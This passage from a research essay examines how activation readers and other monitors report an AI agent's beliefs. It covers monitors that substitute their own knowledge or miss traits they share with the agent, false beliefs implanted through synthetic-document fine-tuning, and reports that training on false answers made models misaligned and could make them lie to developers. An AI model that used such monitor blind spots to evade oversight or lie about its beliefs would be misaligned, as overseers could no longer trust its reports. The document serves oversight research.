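| Food | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Music | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Sport | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Board game | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The second column shows that the reader mostly inferred the country from the name. The first column alone might suggest that it had extracted the country from the subject's activations.

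To find out what the reader answered when it scored low on the shuffled version, Li and colleagues marked the same kind of answers against the original details, which this subject had never been taught. The reader scored 0.94 on country and 0.42 on board games. For example, the subject had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, but the reader reported that he was Pakistani. This is probably the clearest measurement of substitution in an activation reader, and it closely resembles the `sorted()` case.

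The scores of zero on the fantasy version are weaker evidence than they look. The subject had learned those facts, since it could complete sentences about the same people with 50 to 92% accuracy, depending on the detail. But processing "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't require the model to recall anything about board games. The fact can be stored in its weights but absent from its activations at that moment, in which case no reader could find it and the right answer would be that the activations don't show it.

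That explanation doesn't cover the score of 0.94, because there the reader did give an answer. The answer may not have come entirely from the reader's own weights. The subject started out as an ordinary Llama model, which presumably associated the name with Pakistan before anyone taught it otherwise. Its activations may still carry that association even though the subject no longer acts on it, and the reader may have picked it up. The experiment can't distinguish this from the reader substituting its own knowledge, and either way the report would mislead an operator who relied on it.

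A leading question can also mislead the activation reader. When Li and colleagues added a wrong suggestion to the question, such as "The official currency must be the" followed by the wrong currency, the trained reader's accuracy dropped markedly. In the examples they examined, it resisted wrong suggestions about well-known countries better than about less familiar ones. So if an operator asks, "It knows this is live data, doesn't it?", the reader may repeat the operator's suspicion as if it were the agent's belief.

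### Recalling a fact or guessing it

Li and colleagues also tried the reverse arrangement, in which the reader knows more than the subject. They made a larger fantasy version with 200 people, trained the reader on it, and had the reader interpret the activations of an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on it. A faithful reader should get every question wrong, since the subject has no beliefs about these people. The trained reader got between 12 and 45% right, and Li and colleagues conclude that it was reporting its own knowledge.

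In this version, each detail had at most ten possible values, so the reader could also have been guessing. With ten equally common values, a random guess would be right 10% of the time. The score for country, 12%, is about the same. The other scores are two to four times higher, but if some foods were much more common than others, a reader could also beat 10% by always naming the most common food.

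Two other results from the same study help separate recall from guessing. Before the model was trained as a reader, it completed sentences about the people it had learned about, which shows how much it could have recalled. Li and colleagues also ran the reader on a subject that did know the facts, using people the reader had not learned about, so the reader could only read the activations or guess.

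| Detail | Reader's own recall | Subject ignorant, reader informed | Subject informed, reader ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Food | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Drink | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Music | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Board game | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The second column averages 0.27, barely above the 0.24 of the last column, where the reader had no knowledge of the people. If the reader had been answering from its own knowledge of each person, the second column should be much closer to the first, though the first is only a rough guide because it was scored more leniently. Only food and sport show a clear gain from the reader's knowledge. The reader probably guessed most of the correct answers from the short list of values it had learned.

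The Patchscopes scores, from 24 to 50%, are even less informative. Patchscopes produces a separate output for each of Llama's 32 layers, and its answer counts as correct if any of those outputs contains the right value. Thirty-two independent guesses among ten equally common values would include the right one 97% of the time (1 − 0.9³²). Li and colleagues noticed the same problem with the shuffled version. When they prompted an ordinary model 32 times without any activations, it got the favourite sport right for 19% of people, compared with 24% for Patchscopes.

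So the experiment doesn't establish that the reader recited particular facts that the subject lacked. But the foods and sports in this version are invented, and the subject had never encountered them. This supports the broader point that the reader's correct answers drew on its own training, whether it recalled them or guessed. The same could happen with a monitor that has learned the names of a company's databases. If asked which database an agent's activations represent, it might pick a plausible name it has learned, even when they represent none.

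### Identical words with different states behind them

Li and colleagues used models of about 8 billion parameters and readers trained only on LatentQA. Activation oracles have much more varied training, so they might do better. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026) tested the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models on tasks closer to what a model auditor would need.

One task concerned the censored topics that Casademunt and colleagues also used. The researchers had Qwen3 models respond to prompts about the persecution of Falun Gong practitioners, the Tiananmen Square protests and the detention of Uyghurs, and asked the oracle whether the model was hiding anything. They repeated the questions with no activations, and then put them to an ordinary copy of Qwen that had only the transcript. Each of them answered three questions per topic, and these are the numbers of answers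 that detected censorship:

| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Ordinary model with transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tiananmen Square | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Uyghurs | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The oracle did as well or better on every topic when it had no activations to read. This shows that it can answer such questions correctly without them, because it is itself a fine-tuned Qwen model and already contains knowledge of the events. Nine questions are too few to show that the activations made it worse. The researchers suspect that training the oracle weakened the censorship in its own weights, which would explain why it answered so freely.

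The test with missing information is more relevant to mistaken beliefs because it keeps the text the same while changing the problem the model is working on. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete and an incomplete version. In one pair, the complete version describes a swimming pool 25 metres long and 10 metres wide. The incomplete version gives only the floor area, 250 square metres, so the model lacks the dimensions and gets confused. The researchers took 54 phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that don't indicate whether the problem was complete from the model's reasoning on the complete problems. They inserted each phrase into the model's reasoning on the matching incomplete problem, then gave the oracle the phrase's activations from both versions.

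The oracle reported missing information for 59% of the phrases when the problem was complete and 57% when it was incomplete. It gave both versions the same classification in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified what was missing. When the researchers used the confused model's own phrases, the figure rose to 78%, which suggests that the oracle was responding to the wording.

The same difficulty arises in the database example, where an agent that trusts the stale label and an agent that knows the data is live could write the same delete command. The operator most needs a reader in this case, to find out which agent wrote the command, but a reader that behaved as the oracle did would give the same answer about both.

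One objection is that activations at a neutral phrase may not contain any information about the missing dimensions. The model might retrieve information from the problem only when it next needs a number. A related test on flattery partly answers this. The researchers found prompts where a hint about the user's preference reliably changed the model's answer, although its reasoning never mentioned the user. Given the whole response, the oracle separated the influenced answers from the others with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A probe on the same activations scored 0.77, so they seemed to contain the information. However, the researchers tested the probe on the same examples they had trained it on, which inflates its score.

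The oracle's answers seldom indicated when it couldn't determine the answer. About half of its answers in one sample were too vague to check, such as that the model was "uncertain about its calculations". Others were specific but wrong. When the model was working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle reported that the model was thinking about the number of eggs laid by two hens. Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that their oracles guess when uncertain because their training doesn't teach them to express doubt.

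*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked such an oracle whether the subject "believes" it is in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers presented the two options in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out any preference for the last option. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of the oracle's own judgment about the prompt, though. If the oracle can recover the prompt and judges it to be a test, it may answer "evaluation" even when the subject doesn't suspect it is being tested.

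Asking repeatedly has a similar limit. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating how sure an oracle is. For free-text answers, the best method was to sample twenty answers and measure their agreement. They tested this on secret words that other researchers had trained into the subject models, so the oracle had no prior knowledge of the answers. On a question about `sorted()`, an oracle that substitutes its own knowledge would probably give the same answer all twenty times, and the agreement would make a wrong belief report look certain.

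### What readers do pick up

Some results are hard to explain unless readers get information from the activations that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled version of PersonaQA to cover 100 people. They trained their oracles only on the original model's activations, then applied them to a copy of the model that had learned the people's details. With the full training mixture, the oracles for three open-weight models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without training as readers. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

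An oracle that relied on the name would gain nothing, because the details no longer fit the names. The low scores may also understate what the oracles can do, since the subjects' knowledge was fragile. The subjects answered more than 80% of open questions correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing gives 50%. However, training might have taught the oracles to answer briefly with a likely sport or food, which would raise the score even if they didn't read the activations. Running the trained oracles with no activations would show how much of the gain this accounts for.

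Secrets provide cleaner evidence because the oracle could not have worked out from its own knowledge which word a given model was hiding. Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique based on a model's internals.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* also reports a success. The researchers pushed the subject's activations towards the concept of a pirate while it answered a question about its day. When they pushed slightly, the answer barely changed and a language model that read it detected nothing unusual, but the oracle reported that the subject was "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". The subject started greeting the user with "Ahoy, matey!" only when the researchers pushed harder.

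This success may explain some of the others. Training a model on one narrow thing, such as a secret word, can shift its activations in a similar direction whatever it is doing, and an oracle seems to be good at detecting such a shift. By contrast, a mistaken belief about one database should matter only at the few points where the agent is dealing with that database, and the rest of the agent's activations may be the same as if it had known the truth. Good results on secrets and pirates are therefore only weak evidence that an oracle could find the belief.

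The oracles also do better when the possible answers are few and known. When the researchers offered four plausible reasons why a model had stopped and reconsidered its reasoning, the oracle picked the right one for 66% of 15 questions, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the text. That difference is only about three questions, so the result needs a larger test. A monitor could use the same format to ask whether an agent believes a database is live, believes it is a test copy, or hasn't considered the question.

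Better training data might help, and other kinds of reader may already be somewhat better. Natural language autoencoders, for example, describe activations without being asked a specific question. In a guessing game in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), monitors that read the autoencoders' explanations picked out the true account somewhat more often than monitors that read an oracle's answers.

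### Readers that share the subject's trait

In the experiments so far, the reader reported too much. It can also leave out something it shares with the subject. Oracles are normally built from a clean model, and researchers test them on copies of that model that have since acquired a secret or a quirk. A company that suspects its own model of something may have no clean version, so it would have to build the oracle from the suspected model.

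Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tried this with small models that had one of two quirks, a preference for Italian food or a fixation on submarines. An oracle built from a model with the Italian food quirk consistently failed to detect that quirk, even in models that had acquired it through a different kind of training. It detected the submarine quirk about as well as an oracle built from a clean model did. The oracle built from a submarine model missed the submarine quirk but detected the Italian food quirk.

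Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the same pattern with hidden words. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues to one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. When reading copies trained only on this game, an oracle trained on the original model's activations named the word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different word and 35% for oracles trained on a copy with the same word. When the model being read had both words, the oracle trained on a "leaf" copy missed "leaf" but found "moon".

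The oracle's activations still contained information about the missing word. A probe on them could identify the word far more often than chance, and undoing the oracle's training in some of its middle layers made the word much more probable again. The oracle often put high probability on a wrong word, so an operator would get no sign that anything was missing.

Fornasiere and colleagues offer an explanation, which they describe as an intuition. They split the subject's activation on a text x into two parts:

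a(x) = μ + δ(x)

The part μ is the average over all texts, and δ(x) is the part specific to this text. Every question in the oracle's training concerns the text, so the answer always depends on δ(x). An oracle that mentioned anything in μ would be marked wrong, so it learns to ignore μ. If the subject's activations represent Italian food on every text, Italian food becomes part of μ and the oracle ignores it too. An oracle trained on a clean model learned to ignore a different average, one that doesn't include Italian food, so it can detect the quirk.

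Another possible explanation is that an oracle inherits the secretiveness of the model it is built from. Bersia and Gaintseva report that their oracles differed only in which subject supplied the activations for training, which would count against this explanation. Both studies used extreme cases, in which the trait was fully developed before the oracle's training began. Bersia and Gaintseva found smaller differences for subjects they had trained to refuse all questions about the word.

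Neither study tested false beliefs, but the explanation suggests that the effect on a belief report depends on how much of the subject's thinking the belief pervades. Suppose an agent always assumes that its work is a simulation, and a company builds a reader from the same model. Because the assumption would be part of the background, the reader might never mention it, even though it could explain why the agent deletes things so casually.

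A shared mistake about `sorted()` would probably turn out differently. It comes up only when the agent sorts something, so the reader wouldn't learn to ignore it. If an operator asked what the agent thinks the function does, the reader would give the agent's wrong answer. That belief report would be correct, but only because the reader shares the mistake, and the reader would give the same answer about an agent that understood the function. A monitor that has read only the stale label has the same problem.

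Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that oracles are most reliable for behaviour that came from an identifiable step of fine-tuning, because a version of the model from before that step can serve as the clean model. Many false beliefs don't come from such a step. A model usually picks up a popular misconception during its initial training, so every usable earlier version has it too.

A reader from a different family of models might not share the belief, but the evidence on such readers is discouraging. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it got none of the questions about currencies right, whereas Llama got 79% when reading its own. Given activations from a sentence about paella in the Balearic Islands, Ministral answered that the dish came from Japan. Li and colleagues say that more or better training might fix this, and Karvonen and colleagues cite two other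 studies in which readers successfully interpreted a different model. One of those studies also found that models explain their own computations better than they explain another model's. A company may therefore have to choose between a reader that interprets the subject's activations well and one that doesn't share the subject's mistakes.

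## Training on cases where the subject is known to be wrong

A company that trains a monitor to report a subject's beliefs will usually reward it for each correct report. On ordinary data, that reward favours substitution, in which the monitor gives its own answer instead of the subject's. Let d be the share of disagreement cases in the training data, meaning items where the subject's belief differs from the monitor's own answer. A monitor that always gives its own answer is right on every other item, so it scores 1 − d. A capable monitor and a capable subject agree about most things, so d might be 0.04, and this monitor would score 96%. It would beat a monitor that reads the subject but gets only 90% of its beliefs right. Reading the subject with 90% accuracy scores higher only when d is above 0.10.

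The incentive also affects a monitor that has already learned to read the subject. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, d is still 0.04, and the monitor's reading is right 90% of the time whether or not the two agree. In 1,000 items, the reading detects 36 of the 40 disagreements and wrongly indicates a disagreement in 96 of the other 960 items. When the reading contradicts the monitor's own answer, that answer is therefore the correct report 96 times out of 132, so training would teach the monitor to report its own answer instead of what it reads.

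Something similar happens when models learn to answer questions from documents. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, studied a method in which a small "student" model writes answers and a larger "teacher" model corrects them along the way. They trained a student on questions about scientific papers, then changed one fact in each test paper so that it supported a different answer. Training raised the student's accuracy on the original papers from 49.0% to 52.4% but lowered it on the altered ones from 44.5% to 39.2%. When the student had answered correctly from the original paper, it gave the same answer for the altered paper 35.8% of the time after training, up from 20.1% before. The increase was about 5 percentage points where the student had favoured the old answer only weakly before training, and about 20 where it had favoured it most.

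In ordinary data, the paper and the student's existing preference usually support the same answer, so training can strengthen the student's reliance on either. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites a similar result from an earlier study, in which fine-tuning a model on many answers it could already give made it rely more on its parametric knowledge.

Training only on disagreement cases creates the opposite shortcut. If the questions are yes-or-no and d = 1, the subject always believes the reverse of what the monitor would answer, so the monitor can score 100% by inverting its own answer. These are the scores on yes-or-no questions:

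| Share of disagreement cases (d) | Always gives its own answer | Always gives the opposite | Reads the subject, 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 96% | 4% | 90% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 100% | 90% |

Even with open-ended questions, the monitor can learn to report the most common mistake without examining the agent. For example, when asked what an agent thinks Python's `sorted()` does, it could answer "rearranges the list in place" whatever the agent believes.

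The data therefore has to mix agreement and disagreement, preferably on the same question. If half the subjects understand `sorted()` and half think it works in place, a monitor that always gives the same answer about the function can't score above 50%. Xu and colleagues did the equivalent with documents, training the student on the original and altered versions of each paper and rewarding it for preferring the answer that each version supported. Across two datasets and two sizes of student, this recovered 54 to 66% of the accuracy lost on altered papers and kept 80 to 85% of the gain on the originals.

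That only partly fixed the problem, since the student still kept the old answer 25.9% of the time, more often than it did before any training. Showing the teacher the exact passage that settled the question cut the figure to 14.8%. This suggests that whoever writes the correct reports of a subject's beliefs for a monitor's training should know exactly what misled the subject, although none of these experiments involved monitors.

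### Where to find subjects that are wrong

The easiest way to make a subject believe something false is to give it false text. For example, a developer can write a settings file that labels a live database as a test copy, then put the file where a coding agent will open it. The resulting mistake closely resembles one that occurs naturally, and the developer knows its cause.

But a model can go along with a false statement without believing it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 highly convincing prompts for each of 24 false facts and used the most effective prompt for each fact. The prompted models applied the facts in their work but often abandoned them when challenged. This matters much more for `sorted()`, which the agent probably understands regardless of the prompt, than for the database. The agent learned nothing in training that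 contradicts the database's label, and it has little reason to doubt it.

To change what a model has stored, developers can fine-tune it on synthetic documents. Slocum and colleagues start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false claim is true. A language model then writes news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents that might exist in that world, and revises them once. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to predict the text. Writing the documents for one claim cost about $80 with a small Claude model.

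The model typically acquired the false belief after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, though absurd facts needed more. Using more varied documents made little difference when the researchers asked about the fact directly, but a large difference when the model had to use the fact in some less obvious way. Rewording the same statement thousands of times therefore works less well than writing varied documents.

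This method requires a separate training run for every fact or set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid that in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) by training one model to believe whatever appears inside a special tag in its prompt. Each training document followed a tag containing the fact it assumed. They then gave the model new false facts and counted the answers that relied on a fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of such answers rose from 9% for the original Qwen3-8B to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

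A developer could use such a model to produce thousands of subjects with different mistaken beliefs. But the beliefs were weaker than those from separate training runs, and the subjects abandoned them more often when a user pushed back. Because the false fact is in the prompt, an activation reader can also recover it by text inversion without learning to find beliefs that the text doesn't state.

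Some subjects hold false beliefs without being trained to. If a subject's training data ends before an event and the monitor's data includes it, the subject may still believe what was true before the event. When Slocum and colleagues tested events from after Llama's cutoff, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, the unmodified model often favoured the false version, in which the event hadn't happened. But it declined to answer open-ended questions about these events about half the time, so the correct belief report would often be that it had no view. These errors are also all outdated beliefs, so a monitor trained only on them could learn to report whatever used to be true.

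### Whether an implanted belief is real

If a subject only pretends to hold a false belief, training the monitor to report that belief teaches it to misreport what the subject believes. Slocum and colleagues tested for pretence by asking whether implanted facts generalise to new situations, hold up when challenged and resemble genuine knowledge in the model's internal representations.

One false fact was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test generalisation, the researchers asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Models with the false fact in their prompts and models fine-tuned on synthetic documents both tended to answer as if it were true. Models edited by changing the weights linked to that specific fact mostly didn't.

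The two successful methods, prompting and fine-tuning, produced different results when the researchers challenged the models. The researchers told each model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the implanted fact, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave in, while fine-tuned ones mostly held their position and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Such pressure is necessary because, in a separate test, models told simply to pretend a fact was true did well on ordinary questions about it but badly when instructed to scrutinise their own answers.

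Probes of the model's internal activations also often classified the facts from synthetic documents as true, but not the prompted facts. Sutradhar and Roger found something similar with a technique that translates activations from the middle layers into words. When the original model had a false fact in its prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the translations far more often than usual. They hardly appeared for the model trained on tagged facts.

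The method failed most clearly on facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. No single report of that model's belief would therefore be correct. The probability a model assigned to a false fact before training predicted fairly well how deeply it believed the fact afterwards.

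A monitor is probably most likely to substitute its own answer for the subject's when it is most confident in that answer. But the subject is likely to be confident about the same facts and therefore hard to mislead, so training examples will be scarcest where the monitor is most prone to this error. Weaker models that have misunderstood something without being misled might provide some of the missing examples.

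Fine-tuning also leaves traces that a genuine mistake wouldn't. Slocum and colleagues' models sometimes brought up the implanted topic in unrelated conversations, and a few could name it when asked what false information they had learned. An activation reader might learn to detect these traces instead of the belief. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced the effect, as did starting each synthetic document with a marker that ordinary conversations don't contain, but neither removed it entirely.

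### Building the training set

A developer with suitable subjects could use the following procedure to turn them into training examples. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on monitors.

1. Elicit the subject's belief by several routes. For `sorted()`, ask what the function does, offer the same question as multiple choice, ask what the first item will be after a call, and set a programming task that depends on the answer. Put each question to a separate copy of the subject's run, so that every copy has read what the subject had read and no question influences the next.
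2. Discard the items on which these answers conflict. A subject that describes the function correctly but writes code as if it worked in place hasn't provided a clear belief to train on.
3. Record the monitor's own answer. Ask it the question several times before training, with the information it will have in use but nothing from the subject. Repeat this during training, because its answers may change.
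4. Balance the cells. Sort the items by whether the subject is right and whether the monitor is right, and include enough of all four combinations.
5. Train the belief report and the truth verdict as separate outputs. Grade the report against the subject's elicited belief, and the verdict against the facts.

The first three steps adapt methods from other experiments. Slocum and colleagues tested each belief in many ways, Sun and colleagues kept only beliefs that a model held consistently, and Lee and colleagues recorded what each judge would have answered itself. Balancing by who is right is a proposal with no direct precedent.

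The fourth step requires more than a good value of d. If the monitor is right every time it disagrees with the subject in training, it can learn that anyone who disagrees with it must be mistaken. Some training items should therefore include a subject that has better information than the monitor, such as an agent that has seen the orders move to a new database while the monitor has only an old list. In other items, both should make the same mistake.

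In those cells, a monitor with only the old list cannot know that the orders have moved. If developers grade its truth verdict only against the facts, they reward it for guessing or for agreeing with the subject without evidence. The correct verdict is "unconfirmed", or a probability that reflects what the monitor could see.

Discarding conflicting items also has a drawback, because a monitor trained only on clear beliefs may report a belief when there is none. A developer could keep some of these items and train the monitor to answer that the subject's belief is unclear. Such items mattered a great deal in the closest precedent.

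### A model that gives two answers

*DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to answer each question twice, first from a passage and then from its parametric knowledge. The first answer resembles a belief report, because the model has to give what the passage supports even when that answer contradicts its parametric knowledge. The second answer is what a monitor would need to judge whether the belief is true.

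The researchers fine-tuned T5, an older family of language models, on real questions from Google searches. They made up to four training examples from each question. For the question of which country borders both Belarus and Romania, the examples look like this:

| Passage | Answer from the passage | Stored answer | Examples of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ukraine | Ukraine | 85,540 |
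| Altered to say Brazil | Brazil | Ukraine | 30,653 |
| None | Unanswerable | Ukraine | 85,540 |
| Unrelated | Unanswerable | Ukraine | 85,540 |

In tests of the 11-billion-parameter version, a model trained only on original passages gave the altered passage's answer 66.8% of the time. The two-answer model trained on all four types did so 84.9% of the time. Accuracy on original passages fell slightly, from 79.3% to 78.1%.

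Altered passages alone weren't enough to separate the two answers. The table shows how often models gave the same answer twice when the passage was an altered one, where the answers should differ:

| Training examples | Same answer twice |
|---|---|
| Original and altered passages | 92.5% |
| Original, missing and unrelated passages | 99.7% |
| All four types | 18.5% |

The incentive to copy may explain part of this. In the first mixture, the two correct answers were identical in 74% of the training examples, so a model that wrote the same answer twice was usually right. In the full mixture, they were identical in only 30%. But the second mixture had a similar share, 33%, and produced the most copying, presumably because none of its passages supported a different answer. The model seems to have needed both passages that contradicted its knowledge and passages that didn't answer the question.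 For a monitor, the equivalents would be cases where it disagrees with the subject and cases where the subject's belief is unclear.

The two answers were far from fully separate. The stored answer shouldn't depend on the passage, but it was correct 44.7% of the time with an altered passage and 31.1% with none. Neeman and colleagues suspect the model picked up hints from the altered text. Much of this success came from answers that had appeared in the training data. When the answer was new, the figures were 12.7% and 7.4%. Sometimes one answer influenced the other. After the researchers replaced Sigmund Freud with Robert Remak in a passage about psychoanalysis, the model named Remak as its founder in both answers.

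Current models know much more than T5 did, so their stored answers should be better. Two other limitations would also apply to a monitor. The method could only swap names and similar short answers, but an agent's mistake may take a paragraph to explain. The unrelated passages were also easy to recognise because they were about a different topic. A useful "unclear" case for a monitor would be a log that mentions the database repeatedly but never shows what the agent thought it was.

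Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, used a similar idea with newer models, but added an instruction that determines which of the two answers is correct. If the text gives London as the capital of France, the model should answer "London" when told to follow the text and "Paris" when told to ignore it. It gets credit only if it answers correctly under both instructions. After fine-tuning, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 did so 85 to 95% of the time.

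In each model, the researchers found a single direction in the activations of one layer that controlled which source the model used. The same direction worked in versions of the models that they hadn't fine-tuned. It therefore seems to exist before fine-tuning, which mainly teaches a model to use it when asked. If so, a monitor might need fairly little training to keep a stated belief separate from its own, but it would still have to learn to infer unstated beliefs.

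### Better questions for activation readers

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that some faults of activation readers come from their training questions. They think the activations often don't contain the answers to LatentQA's questions about a subject's instructions, so training on these questions rewards readers for guessing or reconstructing the text.

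Their replacement uses reasoning that the subject wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a piece of this reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The reader gets activations from only the first part. The question should be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. An earlier conference abstract for *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls these requirements "targetedness" and "solvability".

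Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of tests designed to make text inversion less useful, with scores adjusted so that guessing scores zero. The original training recipe scored 0.244, and replacing only the LatentQA questions raised this to 0.310. Further changes, such as reading five layers at once and giving the activations more weight in the reader's input, raised it to 0.435. According to the abstract, reading several layers brought no substantial benefit, so that part of the gain may be fragile. The improved readers were less vague and invented fewer details, though they still did so often.

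The most useful change for belief reports is to train the reader to predict what the subject went on to write, whether or not it was true. If the subject was about to make a mistake, the correct answer is that mistake. This is better than training on statements labelled true or false, which rewards a reader for getting the facts right.

But the new questions don't specifically target mistakes, and a reader is normally a fine-tuned copy of the subject, so it would often continue the same reasoning in much the same way. It could recover the first part of the text, finish the reasoning itself and report the result, and d might be well below 0.10.

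Developers could address this by collecting cases where an ordinary copy of the reader disagrees with the subject. They would give the copy the first part as text and keep the questions it answers differently from the subject. The pipeline for this mostly exists, but Bauer and colleagues don't report trying it. They did find that additional training on narrow tasks consistently failed to make a reader better than a simple probe, so training on false beliefs alone might not help much.

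Readers built from Qwen models often answered "No" whatever the question. On a test for flattery, the original reader was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" ranked the flattering cases above the others with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, so the reader had picked up useful information that its answers didn't convey. A training set for belief reports should probably balance "Yes" and "No" answers, as well as agreement and disagreement.

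### Imaginary mistakes and weaker verdicts

Disagreements are far more common in balanced training data than in real use. If they make up half the training items but only 4% of real ones, a monitor that reads the subject's belief correctly 90% of the time will report 132 disagreements per 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and 96 of those reports will be false. Operators who investigated every report would soon stop trusting the monitor.

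Telling the monitor how rare disagreement is would correct its confidence but bring back the original problem. When its reading contradicted its own answer, it would assign only a 27% probability (36 out of 132) to the subject really disagreeing, so its best single answer would again be its own. A reported disagreement is more likely real than not only if the reading is right more than 1 − d of the time, which is 96% here.

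A monitor that falls short of this can still report the probability. An operator might well pause a deletion if told there is a 27% chance that the agent has mistaken live data for a test copy. A report that gave only the most likely belief would omit that chance.

DisentQA shows a small version of the same side effect. Neeman and colleagues examined 73 questions that the fully trained model got wrong from original passages and the simpler model got right. The fully trained model had learned that passages can lack an answer, and for eight of these questions it answered "unanswerable" even though the passage contained the answer.

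Training can also weaken the truth verdict. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology, with eight documents before each question. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when later documents supported the right answer, but worse when there were no documents or when the documents supported a wrong answer. The researchers attribute this to models having less need to store information during training when they can find it in the text.

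Training on belief reports could have a similar effect, because the answer always comes from the subject. The monitor might become worse at judging the truth from its own knowledge, or accept the subject's reasoning too readily. Something like this happened to the DisentQA model trained only on original and altered passages. When given an altered passage, it usually repeated the false answer as its own, and only 9.2% of the answers it was supposed to give from its own knowledge were correct, compared with 44.7% for the fully trained model.

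A company could counter this by also training the monitor on plain factual questions that involve no subject, and on false claims it should reject. It could also leave the verdict to a separate model that never trains on belief reports. Both ideas are untested for monitors.

### Attributing a falsehood and asserting one

In this kind of training, a monitor repeatedly writes out claims it has good reason to think are false, which might harm its behavior on other tasks. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning a model on false but harmless answers can make it misaligned in general, so that it gives harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions.

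Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. After training on the mildest mathematical errors, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the worst. In all four subjects, the more strongly the model had disbelieved the answers before training, the more misaligned it became.

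They then changed single facts about 12 recent events and used a probe to measure how strongly each model still represented the true version after learning to state the false one. This measure correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. The researchers also produced the training data in two ways. In one, they instructed a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. In the other, they described a world in which the outcome had happened. The second method caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Safety filters flagged almost none of the data from either method.

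Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from inconsistency between what a model asserts and what it still represents as true. If they are right, a faithful monitor should be largely safe, because "The agent believes that this is a test copy" is a true sentence, and the monitor then states that the belief is false. The experiments also removed the instructions before training, so the models learned to assert the falsehoods as their own, whereas a monitor's training examples would keep the question about the agent.

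But nobody appears to have tested this, and there are reasons for doubt. Fine-tuning makes particular words more probable. If the correct entry in a form's belief field is just "test copy", the training example closely resembles one that teaches the model to assert a falsehood. Steele and colleagues found that small models store the answer they will report in the same part of their activations whether it is someone's belief or reality, so training on false beliefs could plausibly affect what a model says about reality. Full sentences that name the agent seem safer than bare entries.

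Errors in the training labels are a more direct risk. If a label attributes a belief to an agent whose log plainly shows otherwise, or gives a truth verdict that contradicts all the evidence the monitor had, the monitor learns to assert something it has reason to disbelieve. This is much closer to what Villegas-Suarez and colleagues studied.

To test whether learning to attribute false claims to an agent makes a monitor misaligned, a developer could train three copies of the monitor on the same false claims. The first would be trained to assert the claims, the second to attribute them to an agent, and the third to attribute them and say they are false. If attribution is harmless, only the first copy should give misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

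The finding may apply more directly to the subjects. A subject that states an implanted fact while still representing the truth matches the condition with the most misalignment, and a misaligned subject may lie when developers ask what it believes. The paper didn't test fine-tuning on synthetic documents, which may resemble the less harmful version because the documents describe a world in which the fact is true. Until someone checks, developers should test deliberately mistaken subjects for misalignment before using the subjects' answers as labels.

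## Training on the subject's behaviour and activations instead of belief labels

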